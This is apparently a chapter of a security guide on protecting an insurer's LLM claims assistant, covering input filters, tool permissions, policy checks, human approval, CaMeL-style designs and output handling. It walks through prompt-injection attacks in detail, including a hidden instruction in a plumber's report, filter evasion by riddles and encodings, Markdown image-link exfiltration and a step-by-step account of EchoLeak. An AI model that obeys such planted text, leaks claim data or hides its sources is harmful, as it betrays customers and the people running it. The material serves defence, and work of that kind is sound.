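Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher. Sending the same text 20 times is little more than one attempt, because the filter will usually return the same verdict. A filter might also catch 19 kinds of attack every time and always miss the twentieth. Its detection rate would be 95% on an even mixture of the 20 kinds, but an attacker who tried each kind in turn would be certain to get through, while one who used only one of the 19 never would.

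Attackers also learn from failures, because the prepared message that Bedrock returns after a block shows them that the filter has reacted. They can then change a few words and try again. A successful version may work many times, until somebody notices and the provider updates the filter. The insurer can cut these attempts short by suspending an account after several alarms.

To succeed, an attack must get past the filter and then deceive the main model. The same wording affects both steps, so the overall success rate can't be found by simply multiplying the two rates. For example, disguising an instruction as a riddle may help it pass the filter but make the model less likely to follow it, or the model may solve the riddle and follow the instruction.

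### What tests of filters have found

Neither AWS nor Microsoft gives detection or false-alarm rates in the documents that describe these filters. Customers therefore can't use those documents to compare Bedrock's High setting with Prompt Shields, or to estimate how many legitimate requests either would block.

Scores on fixed sets of attacks would be as limited a measure of filters as they are of models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to a defence could defeat most of the published defences they examined, including filters. Hosted detectors such as Prompt Shields are also known to be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

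Anthropic's adaptive tests of Claude Opus 5, described in the previous section, suggest how much a filter can add to a resistant model. The safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by about two thirds in coding, by about half in computer use, and to zero in the browser. In the earlier test of Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, they cut the rate of success within 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

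In these tests, a developer evaluated its own filters, so the results don't show how well Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields or Model Armor would perform. The figures also omit false alarms, and a filter can score very well against attacks by blocking too much. Still, the results suggest that the benefit varies considerably with the setting and that an insurer should measure it on its own application.

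In Bedrock's detect mode, the filter reports what it would have blocked but takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using this mode to find false positives and negatives before switching on blocking. Microsoft's annotation mode can serve the same purpose.

The insurer would need a fair number of examples to estimate the filter's error rates. If 1,000 ordinary questions produced ten false alarms, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. If the filter caught 95 of 100 test attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. The test attacks should include letters and reports in the claimants' own languages, and some that a tester has rewritten after seeing the filter block them.

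### The argument over keeping filters

Red Hat thinks the industry relies too heavily on guardrails. A filter has to be fast, so it normally uses a smaller model than the application does. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle, a poem or legal language that the main model can interpret but the filter can't. Using an equally capable model as the filter would make every request slower and more expensive, and an attacker might get past that model too.

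Encoded text is hard to filter because, as AWS points out, attackers can nest one encoding inside another or mix encoded fragments with ordinary sentences. Trying every possible decoding before checking the text would take a lot of computation and cause false alarms on harmless strings such as product codes. The insurer's claim and policy numbers could easily look like encoded text.

A check later in the process can catch some attacks that the input filter misses. An attacker may hide the instruction in a riddle, but the resulting email may still contain a readable account number. The later check is less effective if the attacker also tells the model to disguise the stolen data.

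Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites but can't replace secure code. The comparison seems fair, and it is also a reason to keep guardrails. Many attackers reuse old prompts unchanged, and a filter can stop those at little cost to the insurer. An attacker who has to invent a new prompt needs more time and skill, and the failed attempts leave evidence.

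Records of what a filter catches may be as useful as the blocking itself. AWS advises customers to monitor how often their guardrails mask or block text, because an increase may mean that someone is trying to manipulate the system. Microsoft's security monitoring service, Defender for Cloud, displays alerts for attacks that Prompt Shields detects.

However, a daily total would often hide the attack. In the example above, random variation could easily move the 9,999 false alarms up or down by 100, which is as many as all the detected attacks would add. Grouping alarms by account or document is much more useful. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest customer has about a one in 700,000 chance of triggering five or more alarms in 20 messages, if the alarms are independent. But some customers write in a style that tends to trigger the filter, so the insurer should look at the messages before suspending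 anyone. Someone should also read a plumber's report that triggers an alarm each time the search returns it.

Blocking and alerts won't help much if the harmful action looks normal. The email to the supposed loss adjuster might be a polite note with a claim file attached. The insurer's own staff send such emails every day, so the insurer would soon switch off a classifier that blocked them all.

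## Limiting what the model can do through its tools

Even if every filter misses the email to the supposed loss adjuster, the insurer can limit which emails the assistant can send.

OWASP treats a lack of such limits as Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026). The previous edition's entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defines it as the vulnerability that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to cause damaging actions. The same weakness can cause harm without an attacker, for example if the insurer's model confuses two claim numbers and emails one customer's letter to another.

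### Functions, permissions and autonomy

The 2025 entry lists three causes, and the security training company HackerDNA (2026) reports that the 2026 edition keeps them. All three could easily apply to the claims assistant.

Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the application needs. To send email, the insurer might install a ready-made connector that can also search the mailbox and delete or forward messages. The orchestration code puts a description of every function in the context window, so a hidden instruction could lead the model to call any of them. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to remove.

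A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. Suppose the database tool has a single function, which reads a claim, but connects with an account that can also change and delete records. The model can't normally delete anything through this tool. But if the tool pastes the claim number supplied by the model into a SQL command, an attacker can use SQL injection to delete records. With a read-only account, the attacker could use the same flaw to read claims but not to change or delete them.

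An application has excessive autonomy if it carries out high-impact actions without independent confirmation. The claims assistant has this problem if it sends a claim file as soon as the model outputs a request to send it.

OWASP illustrates the three causes with a personal assistant that summarises a user's email. A hostile message makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. The developer could have prevented this with a tool that only reads mail, a sign-in that only permits reading, or a rule that the user must press "send". The claims assistant is a harder case because it has to send email, so the insurer can't remove the function or the permission.

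### The confused deputy

A program with wide permissions can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

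The claims assistant is in the same position as the compiler when the neighbour asks it for the flooded-kitchen claim, because its account can read every claim. The orchestration code can restrict each query to the signed-in customer, but this works only as long as the programmers remember to include the restriction in every query they write.

A sturdier arrangement is to have the assistant act under the user's own permissions, which OWASP also recommends. It suggests OAuth, a protocol through which a user can give a program limited access. In the claims assistant, this could work as follows:

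1. The policyholder signs in, and the orchestration code receives the session token.
2. The code exchanges that token for one that names both the policyholder and the assistant, and that only allows reading claims.
3. The database tool presents the new token with its query.
4. The database returns only records that belong to the named policyholder.

The neighbour can now type any claim number, and the model can put it in a tool call, but the database will return nothing. The database applies the restriction even if a programmer forgets to include it in a query.

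This limits the damage from the plumber's report but doesn't prevent it. The policyholder is entitled to read the claim file, so the assistant can still fetch it and email it to the attacker. But if the insurer has 200,000 customers, an attack on one session can now expose only one customer's files instead of everyone's.

Running an assistant with its user's permissions gives less protection when those permissions are wide. If a claims handler is allowed to read 5,000 files, an internal assistant acting for that handler can read them too. Some agents, such as one that sorts letters overnight, run with no user present, so the insurer has to give them their own accounts with narrow permissions.

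When agents pass work to each other, it becomes harder to know who requested it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that OAuth tokens don't record the history of a delegation, so by the third handover no cryptographic link remains to the user or agent that started the task. It recommends narrowing permissions at each step and mentions newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, that suit such chains. If the insurer added a payments agent, the claims assistant could give it a token valid for only one claim and one amount, and the payments agent couldn't expand the token's permissions.

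### Narrow tools and credentials for a single operation

Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list, recommends giving the model read-only tools, running its requests under the user's own identity with limited permissions, placing a policy check between the model and other systems, and requiring human approval for anything hard to reverse. None of these measures depends on the model detecting an attack. Constantin (2026) reports this advice in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* and notes that Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company.

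Giving the model narrow tools is probably the cheapest way to limit what it can do. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command when the application only has to write a file. The claims assistant's email tool is fairly open-ended too, because the model supplies the recipient, subject and body. The insurer could replace it with a tool that sends the decision letter for one claim. The model would supply only the claim number, and the tool's code would look up the address and attach the letter. A hidden instruction couldn't get the model to specify another recipient, because the tool would have no field for one.

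The replacement is less useful because it couldn't give a policyholder the reason in plain English or send a question to a surveyor. The insurer could add a tool for each task, but fifty narrow tools would take a lot of work to maintain, and the model might pick the wrong one.

The orchestration code can also request a separate credential for each operation. For the flooded-kitchen question, it might get one that allows it to read a single customer's claims for 60 seconds and another that allows it to send one email. It keeps both out of the context window, so the model can't reveal them, and a thief who later finds one in a log can't use it. But if the code can get a credential for whatever the model requests, it will get one for the attacker's email too, so the insurer needs to check each request before issuing a credential.

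### Agent identity and tool policy in the cloud

The large cloud platforms now offer identities designed for agents:

- **AWS:** AgentCore's identity service gives each agent a workload identity and stores the tokens with which the agent acts for its users.
- **Microsoft:** Entra Agent ID puts agents in the same directory as employees, where administrators can restrict or disable them individually.
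- **Google Cloud:** agent identity belongs to one deployed agent, so several agents don't have to share a service account.

Giving each agent its own identity lets administrators set its permissions and see in the logs which agent acted. An identity isn't enough to determine whether a particular email is appropriate. That requires a policy check on every call, which security engineers call complete mediation. OWASP advises enforcing authorisation in other systems rather than relying on a model to decide whether an action is allowed.

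AgentCore can limit tool calls at the same gateway that can run Bedrock's filters on them. The insurer writes rules in Cedar, a policy language developed by AWS, and the gateway checks each call against them. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. If the insurer forgets a rule, the result is therefore usually a refused call and a complaint, as with the list of approved models. But the rules don't apply if a developer connects the assistant directly to the mail service.

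Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes a policy component, described in its *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*. The component receives a snapshot of what an agent is about to do and returns a verdict, which the surrounding program must enforce. The same snapshot under the same policy always gets the same verdict, and the component fails closed, meaning that it denies the action if an error occurs. It keeps no memory between calls, so if the insurer wants stricter rules after the assistant has read an outsider's letter, the insurer's own code has to include that fact in the snapshot.

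Microsoft developed the specification because developers currently scatter their controls across system prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines. It says general policy engines don't specify when to consult them during an agent's work or what information to collect. This objection seems fair, because even if a developer writes a simple rule that compares a recipient with a claim record, they can easily forget to call it from one of five places that send email.

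### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, a separate project with the same initials, addresses this problem across different vendors' products. It first appeared as version 0.1.0 on May 27, 2026, according to Fogel (2026), who works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced on September 2, 2026, that it had received the standard as a donation.

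The Agent Control Standard defines hooks, fixed points where an agent pauses for a policy check. Its launch announcement lists hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, moving from planning to execution, storing a memory, running code and starting another agent. At each hook, a separate "Guardian Agent" evaluates the proposed step and allows, denies or modifies it. In the claims assistant, a denial would stop the email, while a modification could remove the attachment and let the message be sent. The standard also covers records of what an agent did and inventories of its models and tools.

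OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* presents the hooks as a way to use one set of policies across different agent frameworks, which is their main attraction. Fogel gives the example of an agent that starts in a programmer's editor, calls an MCP server, runs on a build machine and writes to an online business application. The agent's identity may change at every step, and its controls don't carry over from one step to the next. With common hooks, the insurer could apply one rule about claim files to both the claims assistant and an assistant it had bought ready-made.

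That depends on vendors adding the hooks, and the standard is young. In a July 2026 copy of its roadmap, the Agent Control Standard project planned a working agent that supports "deny" and "modify" only for version 3, along with extensions to MCP and to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Products may well implement denial sooner by other means. If a vendor says its product "supports ACS", an insurer should ask which of the two specifications the vendor means and whether the product can block a call or only report it.

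Michael Bargury, who co-created the standard, also co-founded Zenity, which sells agent security, and Pillar has a similar commercial interest. The specification is open source, so this is not a strong objection to using it. But the standard only passes the policy's decision to the agent, and the insurer still has to work out who may receive a claim file.

### A rule for one email

Suppose the plumber's report has deceived the model, which asks to email the flooded-kitchen file to the false loss adjuster. Before doing anything, the orchestration code applies this rule:

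```
record = database entry for call.claim_number

ALLOW send_email IF
    record.customer_id = session.customer_id
    AND call.recipient = record.customer_email
    AND call.attachment belongs to record
OTHERWISE refuse and log the call
```

The code takes the customer number from the session token and the correct address from the database, not from the attacker's text. It then compares the whole address in the call with the correct one, character by character. The lookalike address doesn't match, so the code rejects the call, however persuasive the plumber's paragraph is and however many times the attacker tries.

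The rule has to run where the claim record is available. A cloud gateway may receive only the tool call and the user's token. If so, the insurer should make the comparison in the email tool itself or add the verified address to the token.

The rule still lets several attacks through:

| Attack | What happens under the rule | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the assistant tell the policyholder to phone a fraudster | The email goes out, because the recipient is correct | Fixed letter templates, with telephone numbers from the insurer's records |
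| A criminal persuades staff to change the email address on the claim, then triggers the email | The email goes to the criminal | A waiting period after a change, and a notice to the old address |
| A thief signs in with the policyholder's password | The email goes to the policyholder, but the thief can read the answer in the chat | Stronger sign-in |
| Hidden text makes the assistant put claim details into a link in its answer | The rule doesn't apply, because nobody sends an email | Checks on the output |

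The fraudster's phone number may be the most serious of these. The message comes from the insurer's real address, concerns a real claim and reaches a customer who is expecting a reply, so the customer has good reason to trust it. The recipient rule stops theft by email, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from writing something false.

The insurer could also weaken the rule by making it more convenient. Suppose staff complain that the assistant can't write to tradespeople, so a programmer changes the second condition to accept any address on the claim record. That record includes the plumber's address, so if the plumber wrote the hidden instruction, the rule would now allow the assistant to send them the file. To prevent this, the insurer would need to specify what each person on the claim may receive. For example, the plumber could see the repair order but not the medical notes.

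OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but notes that they reduce damage rather than prevent it. A limit of three emails per claim per day would hardly inconvenience an honest customer and would stop a manipulated assistant from sending hundreds of messages, but the first stolen file would already have been sent.

### Human approval and habitual consent

The insurer can ask a person to approve actions that a rule can't judge. OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, as does *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's Android Developers guidance on putting language models in phone apps. For example, a claims handler may know that the insurer has no loss adjuster with the recipient's name.

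Human review becomes less reliable as people get used to approving requests. Suppose the assistant proposes 400 emails a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The handler would see a malicious email about once every 25 working days, after approving almost 10,000 harmless ones. By then, the handler may approve it out of habit without reading the address.

The recipient rule can reduce this burden. If it clears 95% of the emails automatically, the handler reviews only 20 a day. Those 20 include all the attempted thefts, because the rule never clears an unknown address. About one in 500 of the emails the handler reviews is therefore malicious, which is still rare, but a person can examine 20 emails a day properly. Anthropic used a similar approach for its coding agent, Claude Code. In 2025 it reported that confining the agent to a sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because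 the agent no longer had to ask before routine steps.

The approval screen should show the actual tool call, because the model's summary may be part of the deception. It could also highlight that the address isn't on the claim record. After the handler approves the message, the code should send exactly that message, so that the model can't revise the text after approval.

Managers can test whether handlers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake malicious request. If handlers approve half of these, the insurer shouldn't count their approval as much of a safeguard. It also shouldn't rely on the policyholder alone to make the decision in the chat. Someone waiting for money may confirm almost anything that seems likely to speed up the claim.

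### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The safeguards described so far stop a bad action after hostile text has led the model to propose it. Researchers have also designed applications in which hostile text cannot lead the model to propose an action.

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition cites it as a check to carry out before deployment, and removing any one of the three closes the most damaging route of attack. The claims assistant has all three, and none is easy to remove, because the assistant has to read claims, the plumber's report is evidence, and customers want emails. Splitting the work between two models can keep the three apart.

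Willison proposed such a split in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but reads only trusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted documents. The orchestration code stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as SUMMARY-1, and the privileged model uses that name without seeing the contents. It can have the code email SUMMARY-1 to the policyholder, but a command hidden in the summary never enters the privileged model's context window.

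This pattern prevents a hostile report from adding a step to the plan, but the report can still supply false data for an existing step. If the policyholder asks the assistant to email the plumber at the address given in the report, the quarantined model extracts the address and the code passes it to the email tool, even if the address is wrong.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes much of that gap. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anyone opens a document. For the flooded kitchen, the program might look like this in simplified form:

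```
claim  = read_claim(session.customer_id)
report = find_document(claim, "plumber's report")
reason = quarantined_model("Why was the claim cut?", claim, report)
send_email(to = claim.customer_email, body = reason)
```

The order of these steps is the program's control flow. An interpreter runs the program line by line and follows that order whatever the plumber wrote in the report. A sentence in the report may distort the value called "reason", but it can't add a step that sends a second email.

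The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Labels carry over when the program combines values. "Reason" depends on both the claim record and the plumber's report, so its label lists both as sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The insurer's policy could require that a recipient come from the claims database and have permission to read everything in the message. In the program above, the address passes. If the program had taken the address from the report, its label would list an outside document as the source, and the interpreter would refuse the call or ask a person.

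This is closer to a parameterised query than anything the model's training can achieve. The guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model's output, because that output can't change the steps or remove a label. But it depends on a correct interpreter and on a sensible policy, which someone has to write for every tool.

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. If the report causes the quarantined model to wrongly output that the claim is fully approved, the policyholder still receives a false email. Private data can also leak indirectly, for example if an outsider can see how many times a program repeats a step and that number depends on the data.

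Another limitation is that the privileged model has to plan without reading the documents, so it can't follow a request such as "do whatever the surveyor's letter asks" unless its program lists the possible actions in advance. An unrestricted assistant could carry out that request, but it could also carry out any instructions an attacker had added to the letter.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to follow it:

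- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and doesn't read the results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model settles the list of tool calls before it reads any outside text.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no, which the application then combines.
- **Dual LLM:** one model plans and another reads, as in Willison's proposal.
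- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the application removes text from the context window when it is no longer necessary, such as the user's wording after the model has turned it into a database query.

The paper works through ten example applications and argues that developers should give up some generality for security. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, but useful guarantees are possible for agents with a specific job.

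The claims assistant has such a job, since most of its questions need the same few steps: find the claim, search the documents, write an answer, and perhaps send it. The insurer could program that sequence and use the model only for the reading and writing. The assistant would then hardly be an agent, but few policyholders would notice. A coding agent would lose much more from a fixed sequence, because its next step often depends on an error message.

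### What the defence costs

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures an agent's usefulness and security together. It sets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, in simulated versions of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. The researchers pair these tasks with attacks to create 629 security tests, in which they plant an instruction in something a tool returns. For example, they might add a line to the bill telling the agent to send money to an attacker.

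The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Programs check the final state of the simulated accounts, so the scoring doesn't rely on another model. An agent that refuses to open any bill would be secure but would score badly on the tasks.

CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper gave 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also used two to three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calls, which makes each request slower and more expensive.

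These are good results for a design that doesn't rely on recognising attacks, but AgentDojo's tasks probably suit it, because they are short and clearly worded and an agent can plan many of them in advance. The benchmark also doesn't measure the work of writing policies, or how often a real user would have to approve a refused step. The insurer would need to test the design on its own customers' questions to find out whether it would lose one in twelve or one in three.

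Performance fell much further when researchers applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a trusted planner that writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent sees anything on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could also change what the screen displayed so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. This attack, called branch steering, required further defences.

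Models have meanwhile become much harder to deceive. If a model resists nearly every known attack, an insurer might reasonably decide that CaMeL is too much trouble for an assistant that only explains decisions. If the assistant can pay claims, failing a few percent of tasks seems minor compared with losing a settlement. A recipient rule has a much smaller downside than either loss and helps protect both kinds of assistant.

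### The objection to restricting agents

Larry Maccherone dislikes the high ranking of Excessive Agency, and he objects more fundamentally to adding more gates and approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that people can review and sign off traditional software because it is fixed, whereas an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He wants organisations to invest instead in feedback, so that a system detects a failure quickly, finds the cause and adapts, which an agent couldn't do if it had too few permissions to make the repair.

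Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells sign-in software, told ReversingLabs that a model that accepts untrusted input may always be open to deception, but what it can do afterwards depends on its permissions, which can be deterministic even when the model isn't. The insurer only has to compare the recipient with the record, rather than predict every line of reasoning that could end in a stolen claim file.

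Hayes's argument is stronger for harms that the insurer can define in advance, and Maccherone's is stronger for other harms. For example, no rule about recipients would catch the fraudster's phone number, but a customer's complaint might. The insurer could then trace the message to the plumber's report and check which other claims the report had affected.

Maccherone's concern about repair also depends on the agent's job. The claims assistant has no faults to fix, so read-only access to the database doesn't hinder its work. An agent that maintains the insurer's servers can't repair a broken configuration without permission to change it. The insurer could give this agent wide permissions to test repairs on a copy of the system, then require a separate check before a change reaches the live servers, though this would delay some urgent repairs. For changes that are easy to undo, such as restarting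 a stopped program, the insurer could skip the check and rely on the quick feedback he recommends. It can't do the same for emailing claim files, because nobody can recall a file after it has been sent.

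## Handling the model's output safely

The limits on the email tool don't apply to the answer that the claims assistant displays on the chat page. If that answer contains HTML or a link, the policyholder's browser acts on it without any tool policy checking it first.

OWASP calls this weakness Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026). Anyone who influences the prompt can influence the output. The previous edition's entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, points out that passing this output on unchecked is therefore like giving those people indirect access to the components that receive it. At the insurer, these people include the plumber, who has no account and has never seen the chat page.

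OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user. The insurer's web developers should be as careful about putting the assistant's answers into a page as they are with a stranger's comments. This also prevents accidental errors. If a surveyor writes "<see photo 3>" in a report and the assistant quotes it in an answer that goes straight into the page, the browser will treat those words as an unknown HTML tag and not display them.

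### Seven places where output can do harm

The right safeguard depends on which sink receives the output.

| Sink | What can go wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Cross-site scripting: the browser runs code from the answer inside the policyholder's session | Encode the text for HTML so that the browser only displays it; add a content security policy |
| Database | SQL injection: the output changes the command | Fixed query templates with parameters, and a read-only account |
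| Shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Command injection: the server runs an attacker's commands | Keep output away from the shell; start one fixed program and pass it checked values as separate arguments |
| File path | Path traversal: the output names a file outside the intended folder | Let the application choose file names, or work out the full path and check that it is inside the folder |
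| URL fetcher | Server-side request forgery: the server contacts an internal or hostile address | Allow only listed addresses, and check again after each redirect |
| Email | Phishing, or hostile HTML in the recipient's mail program | Plain text or encoded templates, with links and phone numbers from the insurer's records |
| Terminal | Control codes hide text or display false text | Remove control characters or print them in a visible form |

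Most of these flaws are much older than language models, and OWASP's 2025 entry covers all of them except the terminal. Coralogix, a vendor of monitoring software, describes a path traversal case in Auto-GPT, an early agent program. An attacker's website led the agent to pass a crafted file name to its function for running Python code, which let the attack escape from the agent's sandbox. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-37274. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.)

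Terminals interpret some sequences of characters, called ANSI escape codes, as instructions to change colours or move the cursor. This risk is easy to overlook because a terminal seems to show only text. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates the problem with a program that summarises web pages in a terminal. A hostile page made the model output codes that cleared the screen, moved the cursor and sounded a beep. According to MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, such codes can also create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run arbitrary code.

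If an administrator at the insurer reads the assistant's logs in a terminal, an answer containing escape codes could move the cursor up and overwrite the line that records a suspicious email. Coding assistants that run in a terminal face the same risk. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not filter these codes from tool descriptions or outputs. That was an early version, so the finding may not apply to the current one, but anyone building a similar tool should test for the problem.

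### Why one cleaning function can't serve every sink

An application needs to clean the model's answer separately for each sink, rather than once when it leaves the model, because different characters have special meaning in each sink.

Text encoded for a web page can be wrong or unsafe elsewhere. For example, HTML encoding may turn the surname O'Brien into `O&#39;Brien`, which a browser displays correctly, but a database search for the encoded version won't find the customer. The encoding also adds a risk in a shell, because it introduces an ampersand and a semicolon, both of which can separate commands. HTML encoding usually doesn't change the dots and slashes that let a file path point outside its folder.

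Deleting every character that has a special meaning in some context would remove apostrophes from names and slashes from dates. It still wouldn't catch a link to an attacker's server, which can consist entirely of ordinary letters and dots.

OWASP recommends context-aware encoding, in which the application encodes text for the place where it will be used. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice and distinguishes between HTML, Markdown and JavaScript even within a web page. The insurer should store the original answer and encode a separate copy for the chat page, the confirmation email and the log viewer immediately before each use.

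Encoding makes the component that receives the model's output treat it as text rather than code. Validation separately checks that the output is what the application expects, such as an eight-digit claim number. Many model services can force a reply into a given structure, which makes validation easier, but a correctly structured reply can still contain a malicious link in its answer field.

### A database query written by the model

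So far the assistant's database tool only fetches a claim by its number. Suppose the insurer wants the assistant to answer questions such as "How much have you paid me for water damage this year?" A developer might let the model write the SQL and run it without checking it.

OWASP gives the example of a user who asks such a system to delete every table. A query that only reads data can also do harm, for instance if the model leaves out the condition that restricts the results to one customer. Parameters protect a command's structure only when a programmer has fixed it beforehand, so they don't help if the model writes the whole command.

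The insurer can instead write a set of query templates and let the model choose one and supply the values:

```
template: payments_by_cause
cause:    water
from:     2026-01-01
```

The orchestration code holds the SQL for that template:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM payments
WHERE customer_id = ? AND cause = ? AND paid_on >= ?
```

The code checks that the template exists, that the cause is on a fixed list and that the date is real. It takes the customer number from the session token, so the model can't supply one. It then sends the command and the values to the database separately. If a hidden instruction makes the model write SQL in place of the cause, the code rejects it. Even if a programmer forgot that check, the database would treat the SQL as the cause to search for and find no matching payments.

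The query should also run under a read-only account that can see only the tables and columns the templates use. This limits the damage from a badly written template, but it doesn't replace the restriction to one customer.

Templates can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. For policyholders, twenty or thirty templates would probably cover most questions, and the assistant can pass the rest to staff. The insurer's analysts may need more freedom. They could let a model write SQL for a separate copy of the data that contains only what they are allowed to see, using a read-only account with limits on running time and row count. The model could still write a query that runs without errors but answers a different question from the one the analyst asked.

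### An image link that carries claim data

Models often format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images that the chat page converts to HTML. Markdown specifies an image by its address, and when the page displays the answer, the browser requests the image from that address without the user clicking anything.

A web request can carry data in its address. Suppose the assistant follows an instruction in the hidden paragraph of the plumber's report to end its answer with an image from a certain server and to add the claimant's bank details to the image's address. The browser then requests the image, and the server's log records the bank details. This works even if the server returns no image, in which case the policyholder sees at most a small broken-image symbol.

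The insurer's strict network settings for the assistant don't stop this. The assistant has no route to the internet, but it only has to write the address, and the policyholder's browser sends the request.

The insurer can block the leak with rules about links. The claims assistant doesn't need to display images, so the code can remove them all. For ordinary links, the code can compare the host name with a short list of the insurer's own sites. It has to match the entire name, because an attacker could include the insurer's name in the address of a malicious site. Better still, the model could output a label such as "appeal form" and let the code insert the address. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon went further after a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q for Business, and stopped displaying links altogether.

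A content security policy (CSP) provides a second barrier. This is a header that the server sends with a web page, and it tells the browser where the page may load things from:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'
```

With this policy, the browser loads images, scripts and other resources only from the insurer's own site, so it won't request an outside image that the link rules miss. But a CSP generally doesn't stop a person from clicking an ordinary link to another site, and that link's address can carry data too. The insurer therefore needs both the CSP and the link rules. The same link rules should apply to the assistant's emails, where the chat page's CSP has no effect.

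### EchoLeak

Microsoft had link rules, a CSP and an injection filter in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and researchers got past all of them with one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which his team at Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, discovered. Copilot answers employees' questions with material from their mailbox, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send an employee an email. The attack, CVE-2025-32711, then worked as follows:

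1. **The email passed the injection filter.** Microsoft used classifiers to detect instructions aimed at Copilot. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, so the classifiers let it through.
2. **Copilot retrieved the email.** An attacker can't know what the employee will ask. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections that posed as guides to common office topics, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. Different sections could then match different questions.
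3. **The model followed the instructions.** They told it to take the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into a web address. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directed the model to use data from inside it.
4. **The link filter missed the address.** Copilot removed outside links written in the usual Markdown form. Markdown also allows the address to appear on a separate line from the link text, and the filter did not recognise that form.
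5. **An image removed the need for a click.** The same gap existed for images, which the browser requests automatically.
6. **A permitted Microsoft service carried the request out.** Copilot's CSP blocked images from unknown servers but allowed many Microsoft addresses. One of these belonged to a Teams service that fetched whatever address a request named. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

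The email also included an instruction to its "recipient" never to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. Anything in the context window could leak this way, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual, asking a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

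Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, Microsoft began fixing it by April, completed the fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on June 11, the day Aim Labs released its findings. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

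Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers, and Aim Labs knew of none either. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, but the only known use was Aim Labs' own demonstration. The evidence that nobody else used it comes mainly from Microsoft, which ran the servers. Customers would have had trouble checking for themselves because the browser contacted only a Microsoft address and the employee saw at most a broken image.

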